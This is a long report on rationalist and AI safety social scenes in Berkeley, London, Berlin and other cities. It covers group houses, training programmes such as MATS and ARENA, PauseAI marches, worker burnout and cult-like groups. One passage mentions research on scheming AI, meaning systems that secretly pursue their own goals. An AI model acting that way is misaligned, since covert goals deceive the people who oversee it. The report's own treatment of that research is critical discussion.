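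The weekend is better evidence about rationalists in Europe than about those in Berlin. Guests from Warsaw or Paris go home after four days, and Lighthaven's festivals have already shown that a good weekend can be misleading. The 2026 event was also held at a youth hostel in Wannsee, on the edge of the city, where guests could spend the whole time with each other.

Berlin also has some ordinary local social life. The LessWrong Rationality Meetup Berlin group advertises a fortnightly reading group on the Sequences and mentions fortnightly EA meetups. Part of its description is probably old, since it still lists the weekend as three days long. Milli set up a chat just for the May 2026 ACX meetup and offered to add anyone who attended to the private chat of the general Berlin rationality group. A newcomer could join that chat by attending one meetup and asking, which seems easier than finding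 out about parties in Berkeley.

Astral Codex Ten warns volunteers that meetups have historically been smallest in countries where English isn't the main language. Berlin is a clear exception, even without a visit from Scott Alexander. The city does well on meetups and invitations but may not have anything like Berkeley's houses, though it is hard to find out how many of its rationalists live together.

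### Oxford and Cambridge

Oxford had the opposite combination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005 to study threats to humanity's long-term survival, and it became one of the first places to pay people to think about AI risk. It also sponsored Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky published most of the Sequences before LessWrong existed. The Centre for Effective Altruism began in Oxford too, and was housing interns together by 2013.

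The institute closed in April 2024. In 2020 the university's Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it from hiring or raising money, and many researchers left before it closed. Oxford is therefore a poor test of what happens when an employer shuts, because any effect on local friendships would have been spread over four years, two of which overlapped with the pandemic.

Rationalists were still meeting in Oxford afterwards. *Oxford* (fenmund, 2025) announced a Wednesday evening pub meetup that October and linked to a local "rationalish" group. Nobody advertised an Oxford meetup in the spring 2026 round, but Skyler provisionally planned to attend one that autumn. EA still had a much larger presence. *EAGxOxford 2026* (2026) announced a three-day September conference at the university's Examination Schools, where guests would typically have about a dozen one-to-one meetings. These meetings are mostly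 for people exploring careers, and the guests come from a whole region.

The institute's closure didn't end rationalist meetups in Oxford, but without attendance figures from before 2020, it is hard to say whether they shrank. Some former staff may also have stayed in town and seen each other at home without ever going to the pub meetup.

Cambridge is similar on a smaller scale. Its university has had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk since 2012. Rationalists held a Solstice in the city by 2017, and the founder of the Kernel Project complained of feeling out of place at such gatherings because of a regional accent. One critic answered that this probably had more to do with who lives in Cambridge than with who becomes a rationalist. About 50 people came to the ACX meetup in 2021, when Alexander planned to attend. Nobody advertised one in spring 2026, but that may only mean that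 no one filled in the form.

### Washington and New York in 2026

Washington has many jobs in AI policy and a modest but well-organised rationalist scene. DC ACX and Rationality Meetups' *DC ACX Meetups Everywhere and Discussion Group* (2026) invited readers to the lower floor of a downtown tea house on 9 May. The tea house doesn't charge for the space, so the organisers encouraged everyone to buy food. When it closed, the group would probably move to an open area near the Navy Memorial.

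The same organisers announced an April discussion in Herndon, Virginia, near Dulles airport, on how organisational culture helps or harms a bureaucracy. The subject suits Washington, and some guests probably knew it from work. The evening included time to socialise before and after the discussion, but a government researcher living in the city would have had a long trip home at nine o'clock or later.

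At least two people wrote the Washington group's newsletters in late 2025, so it doesn't depend on one volunteer. It has also survived a split between its organisers and one local figure, who, Astral Codex Ten warned in its spring list, was no longer to use the blog's name for events. Baltimore is about an hour away and has far fewer policy jobs, but its ACX group meets weekly. If jobs mattered most, Washington should have the busier calendar.

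New York has recovered from the losses that made Zvi Mowshowitz give up on building anything there. Readers could attend gatherings in a Brooklyn flat on Friday 24 April 2026 and in a Manhattan park the next afternoon. The Manhattan host pointed them to a mailing list that is still named after Overcoming Bias, so the group keeps at least one link to its earliest years.

New York also remains the winter meeting place for the East Coast. DC ACX and Rationality Meetups advertised the East Coast Rationalist Megameetup to its readers in late 2025. Like the Berlin weekend, the event draws people from elsewhere. But someone has to live in New York, or care about it a great deal, to keep organising it, and the event has continued without a cluster of safety offices comparable to London's.

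### Rules about sharing a house

A city could have no group houses despite having plenty of willing housemates if the law makes it hard for unrelated adults to live together. The rules in England and Massachusetts do create some paperwork.

Under England's Housing Act 2004, a home generally counts as a "house in multiple occupation" if at least three people from more than one household live there and share a kitchen, bathroom or toilet. The landlord normally needs a licence if there are five or more such tenants, and councils can extend licensing to smaller homes. Most of the obligations fall on the landlord. Four friends can legally rent a flat together, but some landlords prefer to rent to a family.

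An older Massachusetts law on lodging houses requires a licence to let lodgings to four or more people who aren't close relatives of the person running the house. In 2013, the year the Citadel opened, the state's highest court ruled in a case from Worcester that this law didn't cover flats rented to groups of four unrelated students. Cities can still set their own limits through zoning, and a seven-bedroom home like the Citadel was more likely to attract attention than a flat for four. Housing authorities were involved in the Citadel's closure, but it isn't clear which rule was at issue.

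These laws can't explain much of the difference between cities. The same English rules apply in London, Oxford and Manchester, and to the group house in Kent. The rules didn't stop the Kernel Project's members from living together. The members were hurt because one person had signed for everybody. The founder of Berkeley's community centre took a similar personal risk. A joint tenancy would only have spread that risk among the tenants, since each joint tenant is usually liable for the whole rent.

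Cheap housing doesn't do much by itself either. Manchester was far cheaper than Berkeley but had one short-lived group house, while Berkeley had about 30 before the pandemic. High rents give people a reason to share. One reader who replied to the Kernel essay knew of three Bay Area group houses with children, and was making sacrifices to move into one because the housemates would help with childcare. The reader and their partner expected to need no day care, with one of them working full time and the other part time. High costs could still matter where a community wants a big house with spare rooms for guests and events but can't afford one.

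### Comparing the cities

The table uses the most recent evidence for each city. Nobody has counted safety jobs the same way in every city, so "many" and "few" are rough judgements. The comparison of social scenes covers what a newcomer would want in an ordinary week as well as big annual events.

| City | Safety jobs | Social scene | Evidence for the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Many | Strong | Weekly dinners and a choir, 2025 |
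| Boston | Few before late 2022, more since | Strong | 13 group events in May 2026 |
| London | Many | Weak for its size | Monthly meetup in 2025, two ACX gatherings a year |
| Washington | Many, mostly in policy | Fairly weak | Discussions and a spring meetup, 2025–26 |
| Oxford | Many for its size until the institute wound down | Weak | Pub meetup, October 2025 |
| Cambridge, England | Many for its size | Weak | 50 people in 2021, with Alexander expected |
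| New York | Few | Strong | Two spring meetups and a winter gathering, 2025–26 |
| Berlin | Few | Fairly strong | Weekend for over 250 and a meetup for 25–50, 2026 |
| Manchester | Few | Weak | Nine people in 2021, pub meetups in 2025–26 |

The number of AI safety jobs in a city is a poor guide to how active its rationalist social life is. New York and Berlin have active social scenes without many safety jobs, while London and Washington have the jobs but not especially busy rationalist calendars. A couple of these classifications could easily change. If Berlin's annual weekend moved to Prague, for example, Berlin's calendar would look much more like Washington's.

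A head start, the first explanation London's disappointed visitor offered in 2023, is weak as a general explanation. Oxford had an institute and a link to Yudkowsky's writing before LessWrong existed, and London's group was meeting by 2010, only about a year after those in Boston and New York. A head start in houses may be a better explanation. With thirty houses in a few neighbourhoods, people can move without leaving their friends, and one quarrel over rent doesn't end the community. Only Berkeley ever reached that number, so this can't be tested against another city.

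National culture explains even less. Boston is in the same country as Washington and all the American cities where nothing happens between advertised meetups. Astral Codex Ten's spring 2026 list has meetups in 11 British cities and towns and 14 German ones, about the same number per head, though British reserve could still be part of London's problem. One host in Leipzig offered readers food at home and a bed for the night, but Britain may well have equally hospitable hosts.

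The distance between homes is a more plausible explanation. One person who had lived in Boston, New York, the Bay Area and Oxford found that most friends in Boston lived in or near Cambridge and Somerville, a short cycle ride apart, while people in the Bay Area were spread over several cities with slow transport between them. Within Berkeley, though, many rationalists can walk to each other's homes. London, New York and Berlin were also spread out, but had better trains. Oxford was as compact as Boston, yet its scene stayed small. Living close together probably makes it easier to see friends on weeknights but doesn't give people a reason to invite strangers.

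Most of the cases fit the explanation that social life depends on dedicated organisers. Volunteers have kept Berlin's weekend going, and Boston's calendar filled up as more people agreed to host. Austin's organiser left for a job at MIRI, the kind of loss people used to fear, but wrote in 2017 that the replacement was doing better and the group was growing. In 2021, 100 people came to an ACX meetup in Austin, although Alexander had not planned to visit.

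One weakness of this explanation is that people tend to call organisers dedicated after they have succeeded. The Kernel Project's founder moved cities, argued at length in writing and lived with the members, but that wasn't enough. Organisers also shape who stays. Skyler (2026) tells volunteers in *Fall Meetups 2026* that someone who keeps running events may find the group filling up with people like themselves. The organiser will enjoy such a group more than a newcomer who is unlike them.

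Ottawa's example suggests that Manchester's lack of a competent organiser wasn't simply due to having too few interested people. Ottawa's rationalists meet every week, although their advertised spring gatherings usually draw only one or two dozen people. London's can fill a park, but they hold their main meetup once a month. A weekly meetup evidently doesn't need a large city or a safety office.

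Group houses may well need more than that. They depend on trust, money and a supply of replacement housemates. The cities with the most group houses have also had many rationalists, committed organisers and, in Berkeley's case, employers who paid some of those organisers to stay, so comparing cities can't separate these causes. A useful test would be a city of Ottawa's size that gained a safety office while the same people kept running its meetups.

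## How newcomers are recruited and what culture they join

A new safety office is more likely to enliven a city's rationalist scene if it hires rationalists, so it matters how people get into the field. Some read rationalist writing, make friends with other readers and hear about jobs from them. Others apply for a course, a fellowship or a government post, or turn up at a protest. These routes can overlap. Jacob Coxon had lived among London's rationalists but joined OpenAI through a residency for newcomers.

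### Getting in through friends

The community route starts with reading. Many prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's essays and his Harry Potter novel helped them decide to join the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. A typical reader then goes to a meetup or workshop, makes friends, and perhaps moves into a group house in Berkeley, where they hear over dinner which teams are hiring. The reader may also post research ideas on LessWrong, where working researchers discuss them. Good posts can lead to membership of the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot. Candidates have to earn "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators don't consider a job in alignment (making AI act as people intend) enough.

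By the time a job comes up, someone on the team already knows the newcomer. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" with people he already knew than with strangers from the internet. This is understandable, because a small organisation doesn't have time to vet strangers. But an equally able person in Leeds who has never been to Berkeley probably has no friend on the team.

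### Getting in by application

In 2021 the founders of BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, were a handful of people at Cambridge who wanted to work on AI safety but found, in BlueDot Impact's words, "no courses, no career paths, and few people to talk to". They started reading groups, which became online courses. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, the first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022, and the organisation trained 900 people in 2023, when it moved to London, and 3,500 in 2024. The total has now passed 10,000.

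A programmer in a town with no rationalists might now get in like this:

1. Take BlueDot's free online course on AGI strategy, then a more technical one. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work.) Each course takes 25 to 40 hours, in a group.
2. Apply for a BlueDot grant of $20,000 to $200,000 to leave the current job.
3. Spend five weeks in London at ARENA, which teaches machine learning skills for safety research.
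4. Do about three months of supervised research at MATS.
5. Extend the project for another six to twelve months while looking for a permanent job.

People can skip steps, and most who start don't finish. BlueDot Impact reports that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles", by its own definition, within six months, though some would have found such jobs anyway.

Students can also start at their own universities. Around the beginning of 2024, Arcadia Impact was supporting EA groups at four London universities (Imperial, UCL, King's and the LSE) with about 114,000 students between them. Just over 200 people had applied to the groups' reading groups since Arcadia began this work the year before. It also ran Safe AI London, which helps people find careers in AI safety. Arcadia's shared office had recorded 191 users and more than 2,800 visits in eight and a half months. Users averaged fewer than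 two visits a month, so the office can't have been the centre of most users' social lives, though a few people may have come every day.

A student group can also succeed far from any hub. Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that more than 15 members of their Atlanta group got safety roles in one academic year, which they call an outlier. They advise other groups to identify promising people during the introductory fellowship and invest heavily in them. A student can therefore join by filling in a form but later depend on an organiser's personal attention.

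ARENA is far more selective. About 370 people applied for 30 places on the course that ran from 5 January to 6 February 2026, and candidates had to pass a coding test and an interview. The course took place at LISA, the shared safety office, and for the first time ARENA housed everyone in one apartment block nearby, in Dalston. This cost slightly more than scattered Airbnbs but let participants get to know each other after work. Participants rated the LISA environment 9.9 out of 10 on average, and some wrote that it was the first place where they hadn't felt alone in their interest in AI safety.

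### Twelve weeks with MATS

MATS has 631 alumni, and 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, according to MATS. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and by late 2025 the programme was almost as hard to get into as Harvard.

For MATS's winter 2027 programme, applicants first chose one or more of seven broad tracks, such as empirical research, policy or biosecurity. Those who got through could then apply to individual mentors' research streams, a stage that MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares to applying to PhD supervisors. Mentors rank the applicants, applicants rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to make each successful applicant one offer. Applicants don't need to know anyone, though knowing a mentor presumably helps.

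The MATS fellowship runs from 19 January to 10 April. MATS pays fellows $19,200 for the 12 weeks, covers their travel, and provides an office, housing, and weekday lunches and dinners. Fellows meet a mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also see a research manager weekly. Newcomers to Berkeley therefore have a room and people to eat with as soon as they arrive, which can substitute for a group house for a few weeks. But MATS chooses fellows for their research, and the housing is temporary. About 80% of those who apply for an extension get one, which includes housing funding for another six to twelve months. Fellows without an extension lose their MATS housing in April, and may leave having made several friends but without knowing where the local meetup is.

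Most MATS fellows go to Berkeley. The London office is mainly for those whose mentors are in Britain or who prefer to work there. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* also listed it as a fallback for anyone who couldn't get an American visa, though MATS arranges visas only for the United States, not for Britain.

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people replied, or 46% of possible respondents. Of those, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. The most common kind of connection was a research collaborator (63%), while 15% had made none of the kinds of connection listed. One respondent had learned about the field by "osmosis", including from people at parties. Another had joined LISA through MATS and now had friends in several London organisations.

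Satisfied alumni may have been more likely to reply, and a peer they valued may have been a good colleague rather than a friend. In the comments, one person called MATS the most significant event of their life after reading the Sequences, and extraordinarily positive in every respect "except socially". Another came away feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community.

Of the 36 MATS scholars who continued their research after the main programme, from April to July 2024, 45% worked at LISA in London, 11% worked in Berkeley, and the rest worked remotely. MATS explains that a visitor could do independent research in Britain for up to six months, but could usually stay in the United States for only three. The retrospective describes the main programme as the place where scholars learned "safety language and culture". Many of LISA's newcomers had probably learned these in California,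 and they already had friends from their cohort when they arrived in London.

### From copywriting to the AI Security Institute

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse entered AI safety with little prior contact with rationalists. In early 2023 she was a humanities graduate writing material for people considering a master's or a PhD, and she was worried because some of her employer's competitors had started using AI to produce similar material. While reading about AI and jobs, she came across a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI might kill everyone. She kept reading, posted about the danger on X, and gained a following among people in AI safety. She later spent a year as digital communications officer at the British government's AI Security Institute, then left so that she could speak freely.

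The woman interviewed in Shapira (2026) said she had known about effective altruism since her teens but had not heard of Scott Alexander until she became interested in AI safety. Shapira remarked that many of his other guests were more like him, nerds who had grown up on this sort of writing. She did not need a meetup or a group house. Her posts on X served some of the same purpose by making her known to people in the field before she worked in it.

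The institute also mixes its staff with people from outside the field. Geoffrey Irving, who left DeepMind for the institute and became its chief scientist, describes in *Reflections on AISI* some favourite meetings there with experts in machine learning, law, policy and the civil service. He used to think AI companies were the best place for most of the safety research he cared about. He now calls that "a bad take" and blames "a dose of groupthink", among other things, for the narrow range of strategies the companies' safety teams pursue. Irving is nevertheless moving back to the Bay Area for family reasons, and plans to start an alignment nonprofit there.

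### PauseAI's marches

Anyone in London can join a protest without applying. PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Its UK director, Joseph Miller, said in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that only two people came to its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's office in 2023. About 20 people protested outside a government department in May 2024, according to *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (ReadWrite, 2024). A protest in summer 2025 drew a few dozen, and in February 2026 a joint march with a new group, Pull the Plug, drew an estimated 300 at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

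Then Coxon's warning in September made the subject national news. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a copy of a Guardian report, says PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups rose from about 100 a week to 681 in the week of the warning, figures that appear to be worldwide. On 21 November PauseAI UK marched to Downing Street. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) put the crowd in the hundreds, while ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues'* (2026) put it at roughly 1,000. Even the lower figure is probably larger than any gathering London's rationalists have held.

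The marchers are more varied than the readers at an ACX meetup. In February they included picture-book illustrators, a musician, and people worried about how much water data centres use. Many hadn't been following the AI news that week. The day ended with an assembly where people discussed their fears in small groups, a format that would also suit a rationalist meetup.

Protesting can also become almost a job. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* (October 2026) profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who has paused her degree at Leicester to write about AI safety and volunteer for PauseAI. She has handed out leaflets, given talks and helped organise an emergency protest. It is too early to tell how many of the autumn's volunteers will stay, or whether they will become friends. None of the coverage describes them going on to a rationalist meetup.

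### Do close ties help?

People who defend the field's dense friendships mainly argue that they help people learn about new research sooner. After ten days in the Bay Area, Hobbhahn (2022) was surprised to find that the knowledge he had gathered online, which he had thought was up to date, was three to six months behind the research. Researchers there discussed results over lunch long before they wrote them up. Trust also saves time, because a team that already knows how carefully someone works can share an unfinished idea or make a job offer without weeks of checking.

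The lag is good evidence that being near other researchers helped in 2022, though it comes from one visitor. It is weaker evidence that friendship helped, because a stranger at the same lunch table would have heard the same news. An office such as LISA can also provide shared lunches. Hobbhahn himself was uneasy about telling people to visit the Bay Area from time to time, since many lack the time or money.

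Critics reply that a close-knit field hears too little disagreement. Transformer's article on insularity describes Bay Area researchers with close friends and partners in other safety offices and in the AI companies they are supposed to scrutinise. Much of the funding comes from a small circle of donors linked to effective altruism, the largest of which, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. The article also describes London, like the Bay Area, as a place where personal and professional lives blur, so opening offices in a second city may just recreate the same insularity.

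The critics' most concrete example comes from academics who study language processing. They complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks produce their answers, keep reinventing existing methods because they don't engage with academic conferences. The AI professor David Krueger collected the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual places, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Some academics are suspicious in turn, and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared this to how people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion.

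The charge of groupthink is harder to prove. Researchers quoted in Transformer compared studies of scheming AI (systems that secretly pursue their own goals) to the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when confirmation bias and insularity misled scientists. Their warning is reasonable, but a tight-knit group can also be right, and the researchers who gave the warning took the risk of scheming seriously too.

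Defenders can also point out that universities have some of these problems. Academics marry each other so often that the difficulty of finding two jobs in one place has a name, the "two-body problem". Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT write their reviews. A tight network was probably unavoidable during the decade when the field was very small, but that is a weaker excuse now that thousands of people take the courses.

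Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a similar argument about the public, saying that the field shut ordinary people out by preferring long blog posts and private meetings with policymakers. When a survey asked 17 prominent safety experts about the community's big mistakes, being "too insular" was among the main complaints. The people who preferred to work quietly feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on the subject did help inspire OpenAI. But the race is now well under way, so there is much less reason to keep quiet.

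### The case against the Bay Area as the default

In 2022 one effective altruist argued that new American EA projects should start between Boston and Washington. The East Coast has more leading universities, has the policy and biosecurity experts, and is three hours closer to London by air. The movement might also look less like a hobby of Silicon Valley billionaires if fewer of its people lived near them. The same effective altruist made a partial exception for AI safety, conceding that people already working on it in the Bay Area might be best placed there.

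Opponents answered that founders who moved east would no longer live near funders and other organisations, and that persuading everyone to move at once would be very expensive. One reader who was about to leave California to live more cheaply in Colorado still thought the case for keeping the main hub near the AI companies was overwhelming. Another, who had lived in Utah for many years, compared the Bay Area's role to Utah's in the Mormon church, whose members elsewhere often feel isolated and stop taking part. The comparison applies to recruitment too, because a hub that attracts the keenest people can make everyone else feel like spectators.

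This default is hardest on people who can't move. Hobbhahn estimated that the same standard of living cost two to three times as much in the Bay Area as in Germany, with rooms at about $2,000 a month. MATS removes this obstacle only during the fellowship and any extension. Of the 16 scholars who answered a survey at the end of the 2024 extension, between 30% and 50% raised concerns about visas or location, such as the shortage of opportunities outside the Bay Area. London helps some of them, but BlueDot, which had made it possible to start learning about AI safety from anywhere, moved its headquarters from London to San Francisco in 2026.

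### What applicants pick up on the way

People who enter by application may still absorb much of rationalist culture. Among the MATS alumni who replied in 2024, the most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post. ARENA advertises mainly through the 80,000 Hours job board, AI safety chat channels and its own mailing list, because it wants people who already know something about the subject. Wider recruitment might weaken the influence of rationalist culture. MATS now looks for people that the usual routes miss, including specialists in national security and nuclear policy, who are less likely to know the Sequences well when they arrive.

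The ideas have also spread well beyond the programmes. According to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, one of the November marchers, a 33-year-old called Chris, told a reporter that AI could pass human level and reach "strong superintelligence" within a year or two. Rationalists were making similar arguments long before there were protests about AI. Hastings-Woodhouse, who knew none of the rationalist writers when she started out, was discussing Yudkowsky by 2026 and answering a question about her "P(doom)", the probability she gives to an AI catastrophe.

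People can share rationalist ideas without being part of a local scene, and most respondents to the LessWrong census had never been to a meetup. A MATS fellow in London can post on LessWrong and have dinner with the cohort but never meet the people who have been gathering in the city since 2010.

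## Friendship, isolation and strain among safety workers

A safety researcher in Berkeley can find housemates, a partner and friends who already believe AI is dangerous and who may be the first to hear about new jobs. These ties help because so much of the field's work is temporary, and people who change posts every few months are better off keeping the same friends. A 2025 estimate, probably too low, was that about 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations that describe themselves as doing AI safety. Training programme organisers expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, many of them short or part-time.

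If one circle supplies a person's job, home and friends, they can lose all three at once. A researcher who falls out with a manager may live with the manager's friends, and the host of a party may also be deciding who gets the next grant. In a 2022 guide for effective altruists moving to Berkeley, two local organisers warned that having so many funders nearby creates complicated social dynamics that newcomers may not see.

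In a city with AI safety offices but little rationalist social life, researchers can spend their evenings with people who have no opinion on AI timelines, but newcomers may have nobody to spend them with.

### How common is strain?

The best recent figures come from a survey of people working on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and building the EA community. Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, described his team's survey in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in June 2026. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in the field for less than ten years. From a list of difficulties, the median respondent chose six that they had experienced.

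| Difficulty | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Impostor syndrome | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |

Few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder, but 45% had considered cutting back or leaving, and 52% said these difficulties at least moderately hurt their work.

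Far more respondents had trouble switching off than felt lonely. A close community could worsen the first problem and relieve the second, but these results don't show that safety workers should avoid Berkeley. Greenberg gave no results by city, and loneliness might be fairly low because many respondents already had friends in the field. The sample was also small, and respondents volunteered. Even a random sample of 80 answers would give the loneliness figure a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

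Greenberg asked respondents what they would tell someone like themselves who was about to start, and many advised keeping friends outside the community. He agreed. He lives in New York, where people talk about AI much less, and on some visits to the Bay Area he was shocked that he couldn't have a single conversation about anything else, even at social events. Respondents most often named therapy, medication and talking to friends and family as things that had helped. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, adds in her summary that some felt less anxious once they had begun concrete work on the problem.

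Therapists who treat people working on existential risk told Rodriguez that these patients often feel cut off from relatives and old friends, who think they are alarmist or have joined a cult. Some patients had also grown apart from close friends who shared their worries, after disagreeing about whether superintelligence was two years away or twenty, or whether a decent person could work on safety at OpenAI.

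Strain on this scale may not be unique to AI safety. One reader of the results compared them with surveys of young academics. In Nature's international survey of 7,600 postdocs, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Another reader objected that academics are poorly paid and have little job security, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. But people who live from one fellowship to the next also have little security. The surveys' questions differed too much for a close comparison, but the results make it plausible that ordinary career worries explain much of the distress.

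Several employees of the British government's AI Security Institute in London have taken sick leave because of stress, according to Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a September 2026 summary of a Financial Times story. Staff attributed the stress to the hectic schedule for testing unreleased models and to their fears about how fast the technology was advancing. A former employee thought that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can make a workplace stressful and sometimes toxic. Staff can face these pressures without living with rationalists. Friends in other jobs might help a tester rest, but they wouldn't ease the testing schedule.

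### Satisfaction in Britain, America and Europe

The 2024 EA Survey asked people to rate their satisfaction with the EA community from 1 to 10. British respondents averaged 7.0, Americans 6.9 and people in the rest of Europe 7.4. Respondents in Britain and the United States had also been involved for longer, and satisfaction tends to fall with time, so the big hubs aren't necessarily to blame for the lower scores there. People who joined before 2010 averaged 6.25, while those who joined in 2024 averaged 7.55. The survey's analysts think length of involvement explains part of the gap between countries. When they controlled for several other characteristics, Americans were still less satisfied, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

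Chicago had the highest average satisfaction of any major hub, even though the United States had the lowest of the major countries. National averages are therefore a poor guide to what a newcomer will find in a particular city. Someone can also be satisfied with EA as a movement and still be socially isolated.

On a separate question about how EA ideas and the community had affected their mental health, about 37% of respondents said it had improved, 39% saw no change, 14% said it had got worse and the rest weren't sure. Highly engaged people were more likely than others to report improvement (40% against 33%) and about twice as likely to report harm (18% against 9%). The two groups' average scores were almost the same. If this holds for Berkeley, living among colleagues would help some people a lot and harm others a lot, and an average would not show either effect.

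The overall answers had hardly changed in two years. In *EA Survey 2022*, Sleegers and Moss reported improvement for 37% of respondents and harm for 16%. Both surveys probably missed people who had left because they were miserable. The Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team makes this point in *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, and adds that, as far as it knows, nobody has compared effective altruists with similar people outside the movement.

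### Evenings in the Bay Area

The 2022 guide was written by people who liked Berkeley and wanted newcomers to enjoy it, which makes its warnings more credible. It described a "doom-y" atmosphere that sometimes extended to social events, though there were also more cheerful ones. Some people worked long hours and came in at weekends, and others felt pressure to do the same. The guide told readers that they didn't have to, and that it was fine to have more than one goal in life.

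Four years later a university organiser spent the summer at Constellation, Berkeley's shared AI safety building, and described much the same thing in *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*. It was easy to work, live, eat lunch and spend weekends with people in the field. The organiser enjoyed this and thought it made an unusual career much less lonely. But there was a fair amount of burnout in the residency, and some people felt isolated even there.

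One resident arrived with good connections and was fairly sure about making a major life change to work in AI safety. The resident soon burned out, moved back towards a more conventional career and gave up some of their earlier safety work. The organiser didn't think the workload alone explained it. The resident already had trouble keeping work out of private life, and in Berkeley AI safety came up over lunch, among housemates and at events. A senior programme manager's explanation was that people find it hard to justify stopping work when they think humanity's survival is at stake. That could happen anywhere, but stopping is presumably easier when housemates aren't still talking about AI safety.

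Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* reported in October 2026 that a couple of dozen people had spent a Sunday afternoon at a picnic in San Francisco discussing how to slow AI down. The organiser had picked a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. One protester said he now crossed the road in front of moving cars to save ten seconds, because he didn't expect to have many years left to lose. The listing had promised a discussion of AI, so the picnic is weak evidence of how Bay Area friends usually spend a Sunday. The guests may have found it a relief to say these things to people who wouldn't laugh.

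### Working far from the hubs

An organiser in Australia and New Zealand interviewed 35 people about their careers in AI safety, then surveyed 37 people, of whom 17 worked in the field and 20 hoped to. Of the 36 who said how often they had felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing such a career, 14 answered often or always and another 12 answered sometimes. Greenberg's figure was lower, at 32%, but he asked people to choose problems from a list, and his respondents already had relevant work.

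The same people rated the lack of well-paid local jobs as their biggest obstacle, ahead of the lack of local contacts. The organiser hoped shared offices in Sydney and Melbourne would help with both. Even without a local rationalist scene, an office could therefore greatly help someone who currently works alone, much as ARENA's students in London were relieved to find others who shared their interest.

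Someone who had gone home to Philadelphia and an ordinary job after the video makers' month at Lighthaven said the Bay Area had enough safety people to fill sports teams, and recalled enjoying football in the park with some of them. Elsewhere, they said, it was "crazymaking" to think about AI safety at all, because hardly anyone nearby understood or offered support.

makataomu (2026), in *Mental health on the (AI) periphery*, writes for people early in their careers who have little access to safety networks, and describes repeatedly mistaking signs of illness for a lack of discipline. The author put off writing the post for about six months, partly because advanced AI seemed so close. The author's depressive feelings went back many years, so isolation from the field can't be the whole cause. Still, colleagues or friends nearby might have noticed sooner.

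The migration to Berkeley also hurt people who stayed behind, whether or not they worked on AI. In the 2018 argument over Berkeley, one rationalist said they had "lost motivation to put any effort into preserving the local community". Old friends had left, the new members were about ten years younger, and any who showed initiative would probably leave too. The writer worried about having wasted a decade on friendships that couldn't last. Another rationalist, who lived across the country from Berkeley, advised people not to invest heavily in the community unless they were willing to move.

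Moving to Berkeley didn't always help. The same person recalled that many newcomers without high status or unusually good connections had been surprisingly isolated, though much less so by 2018, when many group houses stood close together. A job in London or Boston can spare people from having to choose whether to move. A Londoner who joins a local safety office can keep their old friends, though they may make no new rationalist friends there.

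### When one group supplies everything

A few rationalist groups have done serious harm. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with such groups for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an investigation published in Asterisk magazine in August 2025. The groups included the Zizians, a loose group linked to six violent deaths, and Leverage Research, whose researchers tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Some of those researchers came to believe in demons. Brennan is a rationalist whose interviewees included former partners and other acquaintances, which made the interviews unusually candid but the investigation somewhat less detached.

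Most interviewees insisted that beliefs were the core problem and that isolation made it worse. At Leverage, people spent hours analyzing each other's minds and acted on what they thought they had found. Someone might conclude from passing irritation that they didn't love their partner, and break up. With few outsiders to consult, people could come to see strange conclusions as normal because everyone nearby shared them.

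Housing contributed to this isolation. Leverage's researchers all lived together, which seemed a sensible way to save money, and they usually made friends and dated within the group. Leverage also provided meals and transport, handled their post, and looked after anyone who had a crisis brought on by the psychological sessions. Many researchers gradually lost touch with everyone else, and some felt helpless when they left. The wider community unintentionally made this worse. Leverage's members had to justify or apologise for their employer at parties, so they went to fewer of them.

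But sharing a house can also go well. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, took in Mike Blume when he was depressed, lonely and out of work. He got up in the morning to learn programming because he believed that the future of humanity depended on it. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health. Other people from groups that turned out well remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job and scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. A member of one of the harmful groups recalled ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last crisp showed selfish intentions towards one's comrades.

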